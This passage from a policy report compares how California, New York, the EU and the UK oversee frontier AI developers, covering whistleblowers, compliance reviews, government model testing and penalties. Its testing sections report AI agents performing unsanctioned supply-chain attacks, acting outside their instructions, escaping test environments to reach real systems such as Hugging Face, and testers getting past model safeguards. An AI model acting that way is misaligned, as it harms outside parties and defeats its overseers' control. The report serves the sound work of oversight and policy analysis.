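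Critics say the second group is too small. Winshell calls the protections an illusion because the fine print leaves out many job roles, and Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* describes the definition as "quite narrow". This criticism is stronger for dangers that break no law than for violations. The law would protect a product engineer who told the attorney general that the company had concealed a critical safety incident, but it might not protect the same engineer for reporting a reckless experiment that the company's framework allowed. A member of the safety team would probably be protected in both cases.

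It is also unclear how many employees SB 53's whistleblower chapter covers. The chapter has its own, wider definition of a critical safety incident, which includes a theft of model weights that causes only loss of property. A broad reading would cover anyone who works on information security, because they help to manage that risk, while a narrow reading would cover only the staff who deal with catastrophic risks. The Institute for Law & AI expects that a court may have to decide.

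Contractors have neither protection, unless a court treats them as employees. Early drafts of the bill included them, according to the San Francisco Public Press. The omission matters because AI companies often hire contractors to test models for dangerous behaviour. Covered employees must also judge whether a danger is large enough to count as a catastrophic risk, which is hard to do for a new technology. A danger expected to cause 40 deaths would fall below the casualty threshold.

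Large developers must also give covered employees an anonymous internal channel for raising concerns, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and share the reports with directors and officers every quarter. An employee who suffers retaliation can ask a court to order the company to stop. Once the employee shows that a report contributed to a dismissal or other action against them, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have taken the same action anyway.

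The state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, which would hardly deter a company with revenue above $500 million. A lawsuit by the employee is a bigger threat, but commentators disagree about whether the employee could win damages. Tech Policy Press criticises the law for not providing compensatory or punitive damages, while the Institute for Law & AI says an employee who sued would be entitled to damages.

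MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that New York's final Act contains no whistleblower protections. But the Institute for Law & AI points out that the state's general whistleblower law protects contractors and applies to significant danger even if only one person is at risk. A contractor who tests models may therefore have better protection in New York than in California.

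In the EU, a general directive protects whistleblowers, and the code adds little to it. The code gives only examples of a healthy risk culture, which include telling staff about a whistleblower policy every year and not retaliating against whistleblowers. When the experts who drafted the safety chapter published it, they warned that legal gaps remained and asked the AI Office to set up its own reporting channel. The Commission opened one in November 2025.

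### Third-party compliance reviews

An independent body can also check a company's reports through a third-party compliance review, which assesses whether the company follows its own safety framework. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this from an adequacy review, which assesses whether the framework is good enough. A company that promised very little could pass a compliance review but fail an adequacy review.

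The main expected benefit of a review is better compliance. Research on other kinds of audit has found that employees tend to perform better when they expect one, and they may tell a reviewer about problems they have kept from senior managers. A review can also reassure competitors that a company is keeping its promises, which would give them less reason to use a clause like the one that lets OpenAI adjust its requirements in response to a competitor's release.

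Reviews also take up managers' time, and small companies may be unable to afford the fees. A reviewer with access to security systems or model weights could leak information or become a target for hackers. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public firms between 2000 and 2020. That count does not show how often reviewers cause breaches, and banks and cloud companies routinely use outside reviewers despite their high security needs. A careless review might also give false reassurance.

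How much a review reveals depends on its design. Homewood and colleagues describe three versions, and these are the least and most demanding. The "Big Four" are the accounting firms Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC.

| Question | Minimalist review | Comprehensive review |
|---|---|---|
| Who carries it out? | A Big Four firm | A Big Four firm with domain experts |
| What do they examine? | Sources such as published documents and organisation charts | Also internal reports, staff interviews, monitoring systems and code |
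| What do they compare it with? | The framework as written | A detailed list of controls based on the framework |
| What do outsiders learn? | That a review took place | A public summary, with detailed results for key stakeholders |
| What happens if the company is not complying? | It does not have to delay anything | It delays certain actions until it complies in key areas |
| When does it happen? | At no fixed time | Every 12 months |

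The public would learn very little from the minimalist version. An accounting firm could find that a company had skipped half its promised tests, and the company would only have to announce that a review had taken place. The intermediate version is more useful because it adds a specialist evaluator such as METR, some of whose staff helped write the paper, and makes the overall result public. But even a thorough reviewer will struggle with the vague wording that SaferAI found in most frameworks.

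None of the five regimes requires a third-party compliance review. California's lawmakers removed a third-party auditing provision from SB 53 before it passed, and New York's lawmakers dropped the annual audit in the original RAISE Act. In the EU, the company carries out the code's yearly compliance assessment itself. The code generally calls for outside experts to help test models, but it does not require an outsider to review whether the company follows its framework.

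Anthropic and G42 have voluntarily committed to such reviews. If a large developer included this commitment in its SB 53 framework, the commitment would become legally binding. The company could still remove it, as long as it published the change and its reasons.

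## Monitoring through government testing

A government can also check a developer's claims by testing the model. UK AISI does this with the developers' consent. The EU's AI Office has been able to require such testing since August 2026, but has much less experience of it than UK AISI.

### A UK evaluation from start to finish

An evaluation begins when a developer agrees to share a model. At the UK's AI safety summit in November 2023, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other companies signed a non-binding agreement to let partner governments test their models before release, according to Tech Monitor. But in April 2024, Politico reported that only Google DeepMind had given the institute anything close to pre-release access.

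Access has improved since then. On 8 July 2026 Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, told Parliament that the institute was receiving recent core models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI before release, according to eWEEK's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026). Other developers' practice is less clear. When an MP asked about xAI and Meta, among others, Narayan declined in January 2026 to give a "running commentary" on the models being tested (Narayan, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

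Narayan said in a written answer, *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), that the institute had tested more than 30 models by October 2025. He gave the same figure in April 2026 in another answer, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), so the current total is probably higher.

Developers give the institute different kinds of access for different tests. In September 2025 OpenAI said that, for tests of its safeguards against biological misuse, it had given the institute prototypes of the safeguards, versions of the model that would not refuse harmful requests, and internal policy guidance. For tests of hacking ability, developers have switched off the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. This lets the institute measure what a model can do, which matters because a thief or a clever user might get around the safeguards.

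The tests concentrate on dangers to security. The ministerial statement *AI Security Institute* (Kyle, 2025) lists chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse, and rules out work on bias or freedom of speech. The institute also tests safeguards, and in December 2025 it reported that its testers had found ways around those of every system they examined.

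The developer receives the results and can act on them before release. Ministers and officials use them to decide policy, and the institute shares research with allied governments. Narayan told Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights that the institute also often talks to Ofcom, the online safety regulator. No law sets who must see a result before release, or when. The public sees only what the institute decides to publish, usually a summary with a technical report. The institute has a reason to withhold some findings, because a detailed account of a dangerous capability could help an attacker.

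A developer with a bad result can fix the problem, delay the model or release it anyway. In the April answer, Narayan said the institute suggests safeguards and that its findings lead to "tangible changes" before release. OpenAI's account partly supports this. The company says the institute sent it more than a dozen vulnerability reports in 2025, some of which led to fixes. But both the government and OpenAI have an interest in presenting the partnership as productive, and outsiders cannot see which recommendations a company rejected.

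### Two tests of OpenAI's GPT-6 models

Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the AI Security Institute tested whether the model would attack targets outside its instructions when told only to complete a cybersecurity evaluation. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) explains that other AI systems simulated the whole setting, so the model could not affect anything real. The institute also turned off OpenAI's classifiers.

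GPT-6 Astra carried out supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people rely on, in 29.2 percent of UK AISI's simulations (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*). It attempted unauthorised attacks more often than the earlier OpenAI models GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. UK AISI designed the scenarios to look for this behaviour, so the figure does not show how often the model would misbehave in ordinary use. The comparison with the earlier models is more informative because it suggests that the problem was getting worse.

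The institute had good reason to use a simulation, because its own earlier testing had put outsiders at risk. In late July it had run 122 cyber tests with internet access, and in 10 of them the models took 19 unauthorised actions. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, eWEEK reported, a Mythos 5 agent tried and failed to get malicious code into a real open-source project. The institute found no real-world harm.

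In December the AI Security Institute published a test of whether models could break into a well-defended company network. It built the simulated network, Zero Energy, in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cybersecurity authority. Zero Energy had stronger security than an earlier network and, unlike that network, contained no deliberate weakness for models to find, according to the institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

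GPT-6.2 Astra compromised the network in all 12 of its runs. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 runs it completed and that an unrelated technical fault stopped the twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The quickest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

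The test was easier for the models in some ways than a real attack would be. OpenAI's safeguards were off, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the models a head start. An ordinary customer might not get the same result. But GPT-5.6 Sol's safeguards were also off and it still failed, so the lack of safeguards cannot explain the difference between the models.

GPT-6.2 Astra was already on the market when the institute published this result. The institute said it supported OpenAI's decision to rate both models "Critical" for cyber risk, the highest level in the company's framework. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the NCSC told organisations to reassess their resilience immediately. British law attached no consequence to the finding, and any safeguards that a "Critical" rating requires come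 from OpenAI's framework.

### What the arrangement lacks

Because testing is voluntary, a company can withhold one model, share it too late for proper tests, or stop cooperating altogether. Companies that cooperate also get bad publicity that a rival could avoid by not sharing its models. The institute has so far published Zero Energy results only for OpenAI's models, although it expects to test other developers' models in future.

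The state has also not set a standard that a model must meet before release. UK AISI can report that a model broke into a network in 12 out of 12 attempts, but no rule specifies how many successes would be too many. When the government founded the institute, it said the institute would not be a regulator or certify any system as safe.

Finally, neither the institute nor any other British body has a general power to block a frontier model. OpenAI could lawfully have released the model on schedule even if the Zero Energy result had arrived the day before and alarmed everyone who saw it.

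In February 2026, Baroness Chakrabarti, a member of the Joint Committee on Human Rights, asked Narayan which regulators could stop an AI system from being deployed, and contrasted AI with medicines, which need approval before sale. The committee's *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that Narayan cited conditions in data law on automated decisions, but said that most regulators check compliance after release. He considered AI more like the internet than a medicine, and thought voluntary tests before release and enforcement afterwards were an appropriate starting point.

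### The bill that has not arrived

In November 2024 Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said that the voluntary agreements were working but that leading developers needed binding ones. Tech Monitor reported that he promised a bill in that session of Parliament. The bill would have written the agreements into law and turned the institute, then part of his department, into an arm's-length body, which ministers fund but do not run day to day.

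The government has not introduced that bill. It was still promising legislation in July 2025, when Clark answered a question about mandatory testing (Clark, 2025, *Artificial Intelligence*). The emphasis had changed by February 2026, when Narayan told the human rights committee that he had seen no reason to reform the institute's design but would keep the question under review. When a Liberal Democrat spokesperson asked in the Commons in May where the bill was, Narayan replied by describing progress on the government's plan for AI growth, according to Westminster Brief.

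The incidents of July 2026, in which AI agents left their test environments and reached real systems, put the voluntary approach under more pressure. In early August Narayan defended it but declined to rule out legislation. In a September letter to Liam Byrne, chair of the Commons business committee, Narayan (2026) said the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". He went a little further in an October speech, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026), saying, "We will legislate wherever necessary."

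The same day he told Parliament that the government might amend its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, for example to have organisations identify and report near misses. *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Narayan, 2026) did not mention a duty to submit models. That month the government proposed a power to inspect foreign AI companies, which would go much further than near-miss reports. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) described a government struggling to agree on how far its rules should go.

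On 5 December Blaise Metreweli, the head of the intelligence service MI6, publicly called for developers to give independent researchers access to advanced models before release. "Released models cannot be recalled," she said (Constantin, 2026, *MI6 chief asks AI labs for pre-release testing and China hotlines*). She wanted independent evaluation to become an established requirement, as it is for aircraft and medicines.

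A day later the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a law on mandatory testing. He said it was "not as easy" as passing a law to make the risks go away (Corbett, 2026, *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*). The government wants to agree international safeguards during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027, including technical standards and independent verification.

Reynolds's position does not necessarily rule out the inspection power proposed in October, because allowing officials to inspect a company when they see a reason is different from requiring every developer to submit every model. But after his remarks, it is hard to tell how much the government still wants either.

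### The case for a regulator and the case for voluntary access

In July 2026, the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research group on data and AI, argued for a dedicated regulator that could compel access to models, set conditions for their release and step in when it finds harm. The institute accepted that UK AISI has world-class technical ability. But according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026), it objected that the testers depend on companies' cooperation and have little connection to anyone who can act on their findings.

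The government's best argument for the voluntary approach is that it has produced results. Narayan told the human rights committee that the institute's access to models before release was "unparalleled globally", and the government obtained it without a statute. Companies have shared versions of their models that lack safeguards, which they might be more reluctant to do with a body that could use the findings against them. A legal duty could lead a company's lawyers to hand over only what the statute requires. This is a real drawback, but a law could reduce it by separating the testers from the officials who impose penalties.

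Reynolds argues that a British law would do little to slow the development of frontier models, because companies in the United States and China build nearly all of them. Strict conditions might also persuade those companies not to sell in Britain. British organisations would then lose access to tools they need for their own defence, Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) reported. The EU offers some evidence that companies would keep selling, since the largest American developers except Meta have signed up to at least part of its code of practice and still sell there under a binding law. But the EU is a much larger market than the UK, so a company might accept rules there that it would reject in Britain.

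Light regulation does not guarantee access either. In June 2026 the US government required Anthropic to obtain licences before it released its two most advanced models to any foreigner. According to the University of Surrey, the company could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it disabled the models for everyone until the US lifted the controls on 1 July. A British testing law could not have solved this problem, which British regulation had not caused. The following week, a Commons committee warned that the UK might not be able to count even on its allies, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access* (2026).

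Narayan said in his October statement that the government had spent recent weeks working with the companies and the US government to "retain" the institute's access. Ministers evidently valued this access but did not take it for granted. Narayan also confirmed that the institute's scientists were testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

Another common argument for compulsion, made by the Labour MP Anneliese Dodds in the May debate, is that the institute's testing did not prevent xAI's Grok from producing over 3 million sexualised images. A duty to submit models could have prevented this only if the tests covered such images and somebody had the power to act on the results. Narayan replied that existing law already made some of the images illegal.

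### The American agreements

The United States also began with voluntary testing. In August 2024 its AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to major new models before and after release. Like the British arrangement, the agreements did not give the government a veto. Later that year the American and British institutes jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. The Trump administration renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. A 2026 note by the Royal Australian Air Force describes CAISI's plans to test major companies' models for cyber and national security risks before release.

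### The AI Office's powers

The AI Office can do what UK AISI cannot, which is to require a company to hand over information and give access to a model. Articles 91 and 92 of the AI Act set out the steps:

1. **Dialogue.** The AI Office may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the company about its tests and safeguards. This step is optional.
2. **Documents.** The Commission can demand the documentation that the Act requires the company to keep, and any other information it needs to assess compliance. It must give its legal basis and purpose and set a deadline.
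3. **Decision to evaluate.** After consulting the AI Board, the AI Office can evaluate the model on either of two grounds. The documents may be insufficient to show whether the company complies, or the AI Office may want to investigate a systemic risk.
4. **Access.** The Commission can require access to the model through an API (a connection through which testers send it requests) or by other technical means, including access to source code. It can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation.

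Under the first ground, the AI Office can evaluate a model for compliance only after finding the company's documents inadequate. The second ground is broader because it does not require that finding, although it applies only to models with systemic risk. A warning from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise the AI Office, would be an obvious reason to begin an evaluation, but the Act does not require such a warning.

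A company that refuses to cooperate risks a fine, but companies can release their models without waiting for an evaluation. UK AISI often sees a model earlier than the AI Office would by following all four steps.

The AI Office appears not to have used either formal power in the first four months. By early December 2026, the Commission had announced no formal demand for documents and no compulsory evaluation, though it might not announce every demand for documents. It had said in advance that it would prefer informal talks. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls these a "first tool of choice" and reserves the formal powers for cases where talks are not enough.

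This restraint has some logic, since a company may cooperate informally if it expects a formal demand for stalling. But the threat works only if companies believe the AI Office is willing and able to carry it out. Christoph compares this with the EU's Digital Services Act, under which the Commission opened formal proceedings against the social network X within months of gaining its powers. Those officials had a larger staff and years of experience in competition cases.

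### Technical capacity and legal power

UK AISI mainly does research and testing, while the AI Office has many other jobs under the AI Act, so their resources are hard to compare exactly.

| | UK AISI | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|
| Power to demand a model | None | Since 2 August 2026 |
| Staff | More than 100 technical specialists | More than 125 people in 2025, including lawyers and policy staff |
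| Money | £80 million a year | About €9 million tendered in 2025 for outside technical help with AI safety, besides its own running costs |
| Testing record | More than 30 models by October 2025 | No compulsory evaluation announced |

Only a small unit within the AI Office supervises models with systemic risk. Christoph cites a report by Pour Demain, a policy organisation, that judged the office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended that at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The AI Office can hire outside experts, but few people are qualified to evaluate a frontier model, and the companies and UK AISI want to employ them too. The omnibus has also given the office more AI systems to supervise.

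Britain's testing budget is large only compared with those of other governments. Metreweli compared the institute's £80 million with the more than £2 trillion that the world spends on AI each year, a ratio of 25,000 to one. Most of the larger sum pays for things like chips and data centres, so the ratio doesn't show how much testing would be enough. It does suggest that the institute cannot test everything, even if every company cooperates.

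The UK probably learns more than the EU at present about what frontier models can do. It has more experienced testers, often gets models before release, and has caught serious problems. The EU is in a stronger position if a developer refuses to cooperate, for example because the results are embarrassing. UK AISI would have to accept the refusal, while the AI Office could demand access and penalise the developer for refusing. The AI Office might then struggle to find enough people to run the tests.

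The EU's weakness looks easier to fix than the UK's, because hiring testers takes money and time but no new law. The UK would need an act of Parliament, which its business secretary has just argued against. The AI Office may also gain some of the UK's expertise. The EU, the UK and the US belong to an international network that is developing shared methods for evaluating AI, so the office would not have to design every test from scratch.

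## Penalties and who can impose them

Three of the five regimes give an authority a specific power to punish developers that break safety rules. California and New York rely on their attorneys general, who must sue in court. In the EU, the Commission investigates, decides and imposes fines, and the company can then challenge the decision in court. The voluntary period had no such enforcer and the UK still has none, which leaves bad publicity and general consumer law as the only sanctions.

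| Regime | Who can act | What they must show | What can follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary period (US) | Customers, investors and staff; the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | For the FTC, a claim that misleads consumers | Lost business; an FTC order |
| UK testing | Customers, investors and staff; the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) | For the CMA, a breach of consumer law | Lost business; a fine of up to 10 percent of worldwide turnover |
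| California, SB 53 | Attorney general | A breach of one of four duties | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Attorney general | A breach of one of the same four duties | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million per violation |
| | Office in the Department of Financial Services | A missing or false disclosure statement, or an unpaid share of costs | $1,000 a day, plus any money owed |
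| EU AI Act | Commission | For a fine, an intentional or negligent breach | Corrective measures, withdrawal of the model, or a fine of up to €15 million or 3 percent of turnover, whichever is higher |

### Reputation and consumer law

In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking its Seoul promises by publishing the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro late. The letter got press coverage, but nobody could fine the company for the delay. Bad publicity costs a developer money only if customers, investors or staff notice the breach and care enough to leave, and most everyday chatbot users have never read the model card.

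Under American consumer law, the FTC can act against a company whose claims would probably mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choice. This could cover some broken promises by AI developers. A developer that advertised tests it had never run would be at risk, but the FTC would find it much harder to act against one that had promised to test "as appropriate".

The FTC usually cannot fine a developer for a first deception of this kind, but it can obtain an order and seek penalties if the developer breaks it. Facebook paid $5 billion in 2019 after the FTC accused it of violating a 2012 privacy order.

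In the UK, the CMA has been able to fine companies for breaches of consumer law since April 2025, without going to court first. It can fine them up to 10 percent of worldwide turnover, a higher share than the EU AI Act allows, and they can appeal to the High Court. But the power covers unfair treatment of consumers, not unsafe models. The CMA might have a case against a developer that falsely told British customers that UK AISI had tested its product, but not against one that refused to share its next model with the institute, because no rule requires developers to do so.

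### How California makes a company's promise enforceable

SB 53 gives legal force to promises that a company could previously break without penalty. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework. A later section sets a civil penalty for a developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework". For example, a company that promises biological testing in its framework breaks the law if it skips the test, even if the state has no rule about such testing.

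Suppose a company promises in its framework that outsiders will test whether each model can help with biological weapons before release, then skips the test to meet a launch date. The attorney general would have to prove that the framework contained the promise and that the test did not happen. The attorney general would not have to prove that the model was dangerous, that anyone was harmed or that the company meant to break the promise. California has thus adopted the part of Braithwaite's enforced self-regulation that punishes companies for breaking their own rules, but not the part that requires an agency to approve those rules first.

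The same penalty applies if a large developer fails to publish or send a required document, fails to report an incident, or makes a materially false or misleading statement. The exception for reasonable statements made in good faith does not cover other violations, so a company that failed to follow its own framework because it honestly misread it would still have broken it. The amount of the penalty depends on how severe the violation is.

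Only the attorney general can sue for these penalties, though a watchdog group or a competitor can complain to the attorney general's office. The company can defend itself at trial and appeal, as in any other civil case.

SB 53's penalty section does not provide for an order to withdraw a model or run a missing test. The law leaves remedies under other laws intact, so the attorney general might be able to seek such an order under California's general law against unfair business practices.

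SB 53's penalty section also applies only to large developers. A frontier developer with revenue of $400 million must report critical safety incidents and publish basic facts about new models, but the law sets no penalty for failing to do so.

### Weakening the promise first

A company can often avoid a violation by changing its framework before it acts. If it deletes its promise of outside testing on Monday and releases a model without that testing on Tuesday, it can say that it followed its framework as amended. Failing to publish the change and its justification within 30 days would be a separate violation, but the attorney general cannot sue merely because the justification is weak.

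Deleting the promise from the framework would not excuse a release that had already broken it. If the old framework stayed on the company's website while staff followed a new one, the company might also be misleading the public about its compliance. The attorney general could argue that a change has no effect until the company publishes it, because the law requires a developer to comply with a published framework. The statute does not settle this point.

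A developer could make the promises in its framework harder to withdraw by including a notice period. If the framework promised 60 days' notice of every change, the developer would also have to give 60 days' notice before removing that promise. Neither state requires a notice period, and a developer that wants to stay free to change its framework has little reason to add one.

### New York's two enforcers

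From January 2027, New York's attorney general will be able to sue large developers on the same four grounds as in California. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to the New York State Senate's text. As in California, private parties cannot sue under the Act. A developer can argue in its defence that someone else, such as a criminal who misused its model, was responsible for the harm.

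Both states reduced their penalties while negotiating these laws. eWeek's *AI Accountability Takes Center Stage as New York Approves RAISE Act* reports that the version New York's legislature first passed allowed penalties of up to $30 million. California cut its maximum from $10 million to $1 million, according to a bill analysis by the California Legislature (2025).

DIGIT, the office in the Department of Financial Services, can impose penalties only in connection with disclosure statements. After notice and a hearing, it can charge a developer $1,000 for each day that a required statement is missing or contains uncorrected false information, or $365,000 for a full year. The office can also collect any unpaid share of the regime's running costs. Developers can challenge the office's decisions in state court.

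If DIGIT concludes that a company has ignored its framework, it must leave the penalty to the attorney general. Under the Act, DIGIT must consider passing on incident reports and summaries of internal-use assessments where appropriate. The officials who know most about a developer will therefore not decide whether to sue it. This division also gives the attorney general a reason to build separate expertise, which may be part of the purpose of the unit announced in November.

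### From a breach to a fine in the EU

Only the European Commission can open a case against the provider of a general-purpose model. A company that builds an AI system on another provider's model can ask the Commission to open one, through the channel described in its *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026).

The Commission can respond to a breach without fining anyone. Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, it can ask a provider to:

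- take measures to comply with its basic duties, such as keeping technical documentation;
- reduce a systemic risk, if an evaluation of the model has raised serious and substantiated concern;
- restrict the model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it.

The article calls these requests, but the Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently fails to comply with one.

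A provider of a systemic-risk model can also offer commitments to reduce the risk. The Commission can make them binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. Like SB 53, this procedure turns a company's promise into a legal duty, but here the Commission first decides whether the promise is good enough, and the company can't later weaken it on its own.

To fine a company that ignored the framework it wrote under the EU's code of practice, the Commission would have to show a breach of the AI Act, such as a failure to assess and reduce systemic risks. The broken commitment would be useful evidence, but it would not be enough by itself. California's law is more direct because it penalizes a company for failing to follow its own framework.

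The procedure for a fine has four main steps, set out in the European Commission's *Article 101* and in European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026):

1. The Commission opens proceedings. It may already have demanded documents or tested the model.
2. It sends the company its preliminary findings. The company can ask to see the evidence and has at least 21 days to reply, in no more than 50 pages.
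3. The Commission decides whether the company broke the rules intentionally or negligently. It sets the fine according to the nature, gravity and duration of the breach, and takes into account any commitments the company made under the code.
4. The company can go to the Court of Justice, which may cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

Appealing is risky for the company because the court could increase the penalty. The court can also review the Commission's other decisions under the Act, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 169*.

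The Commission has five years from a breach to impose a fine. Each formal step in its investigation restarts the five-year period, but the total cannot exceed ten years, not counting time spent in court. For a breach on 1 September 2026, the normal deadline would be in September 2031 and the latest in September 2036.

The implementing regulation lets the Commission order interim measures before it opens proceedings if it sees an apparent breach and an urgent risk of serious damage. These measures can include keeping a model off the market. Neither Article 93 nor Article 101 mentions interim measures, so a company could argue in court that the Commission had given itself a power that the legislature had not granted.

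### How large the fines can be

The EU's maximum fine is €15 million or 3 percent of the provider's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year, whichever is higher. The percentage sets the maximum for providers with turnover above €500 million.

| Worldwide turnover | 3 percent of turnover | Maximum EU fine |
|---|---|---|
| €100 million | €3 million | €15 million |
| €500 million | €15 million | €15 million |
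| €10 billion | €300 million | €300 million |
| €100 billion | €3 billion | €3 billion |

For Alphabet, Google's parent company, Christoph puts the maximum at more than €9 billion. Article 101's 3 percent maximum also applies to companies that withhold information or access to a model, though his article wrongly gives a maximum of 1 percent for those failures.

California's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation does not rise with a developer's revenue. A developer with annual revenue of $10 billion takes in that amount in about 53 minutes. Ignoring the exchange rate, about 300 violations penalized at the California maximum would match the EU's maximum of €300 million for that developer. In New York it would take 101, because the maximum is $3 million for each violation after the first.

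Such a small penalty may not deter a company under commercial pressure. Suppose a new model would bring in $100 million a year, 1 percent of that developer's revenue. Delaying it by a week for more tests would cost about $1.9 million in sales, almost twice the maximum penalty for one violation. The company would also have to consider the publicity from a lawsuit and the chance that a court would find several violations.

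SB 53 does not define what counts as one violation. A court could count each broken promise, each model released or each day the breach lasted. A watchdog group's allegations against OpenAI show how much the choice could matter.

### The Midas Project's allegations against OpenAI

In February 2026 the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. The model was the first that OpenAI had rated "high" for cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project said OpenAI's Preparedness Framework therefore required extra safeguards against the model deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities, and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place.

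According to *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), OpenAI replied that it was "confident" in its compliance. It said the safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It said its tests and internal experts had found no such autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex. The company accepted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified it in the safety report published with the model.

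Critics disputed both parts of this answer. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode said the wording did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously, and OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive test for long-range autonomy.

A court would first have to decide what the framework meant. If it accepted OpenAI's reading, it would then have to decide whether OpenAI had reasonably concluded that the model lacked autonomy. It would be awkward if a company could decide what an unclear promise meant in a document published the same day as the model.

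The September allegation concerned another document, the Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI had published in May to comply with the law. In it, OpenAI promised to assess each new model and give it a risk tier from one to three for each of four dangers: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. According to Forlini, the system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra mentioned no tiers. The Midas Project alleged at least three violations during the year.

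OpenAI again said it was confident it had complied. It called the Preparedness Framework the "foundation" of its approach and said the newer document explained how its practices fitted specific regulations. OpenAI had assessed the models under the Preparedness Framework, but the Midas Project said that framework did not assess loss of control.

The September allegation looks stronger because it depends less on interpretation. If OpenAI did not assign the tiers, it appears to have broken its framework. If it assigned them privately, it still had to summarise the assessments and their results in its transparency reports. OpenAI's best defence may be that its existing evaluations were the promised assessments under another name, but that is hard to argue for a danger those evaluations did not cover.

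If the allegation were proved, the maximum penalty would depend on how the court counted the violations:

| Method of counting | Violations | California maximum | Maximum under New York's scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| One continuing failure | 1 | $1 million | $1 million |
| Each of the three releases | 3 | $3 million | $7 million |
| Each missing tier | 12 | $12 million | $34 million |

The New York figures are only for comparison, because the RAISE Act was not yet in force. A prosecutor might try to double the number of violations by treating each missing tier as both a broken promise and an incomplete transparency report. OpenAI would presumably reply that the state was punishing the same omission twice.

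The attorney general's office told Nolan in February that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. By early December 2026, California had announced no penalty under SB 53, but it had sued OpenAI in November over the July intrusion into Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents.

### The Commission's first moves

The Commission began by sending information requests to more than 30 AI companies in the US, Europe and Asia in August 2026, according to *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026). If a request is a formal one under Article 91, the Commission can fine a company for answering falsely or incompletely, even if its model is safe.

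*EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reports that by October the AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. Lawyers disagreed about whether the Act applied, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026).

Neither investigation had become a formal case by 6 December. That day, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that proceedings could open before the end of the month. *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026), a summary of Bloomberg's reporting, said the decision might be delayed until January. Opening proceedings would not mean that the Commission had found a breach, and any fine would still take some time.

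The AI Office has few staff for such cases. Only 40 of its 140 employees work on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. They must also supervise companies that are not under investigation.

### How federal law could remove the state enforcers

Under the US Constitution, valid federal law overrides conflicting state law, which is called pre-emption. If Congress overrode the framework duties in California and New York, those states' attorneys general could no longer sue a company for breaking its framework. The federal law could make a federal agency responsible for enforcement, or it could assign that responsibility to no one.

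President Trump's executive order of December 2025 cannot override state AI laws by itself. It set up a task force to challenge them in court, told officials to look for ways to withhold some broadband funding from states with laws they consider onerous, and called for a proposal for federal legislation. A state that feared losing money might enforce its law less vigorously or repeal it.

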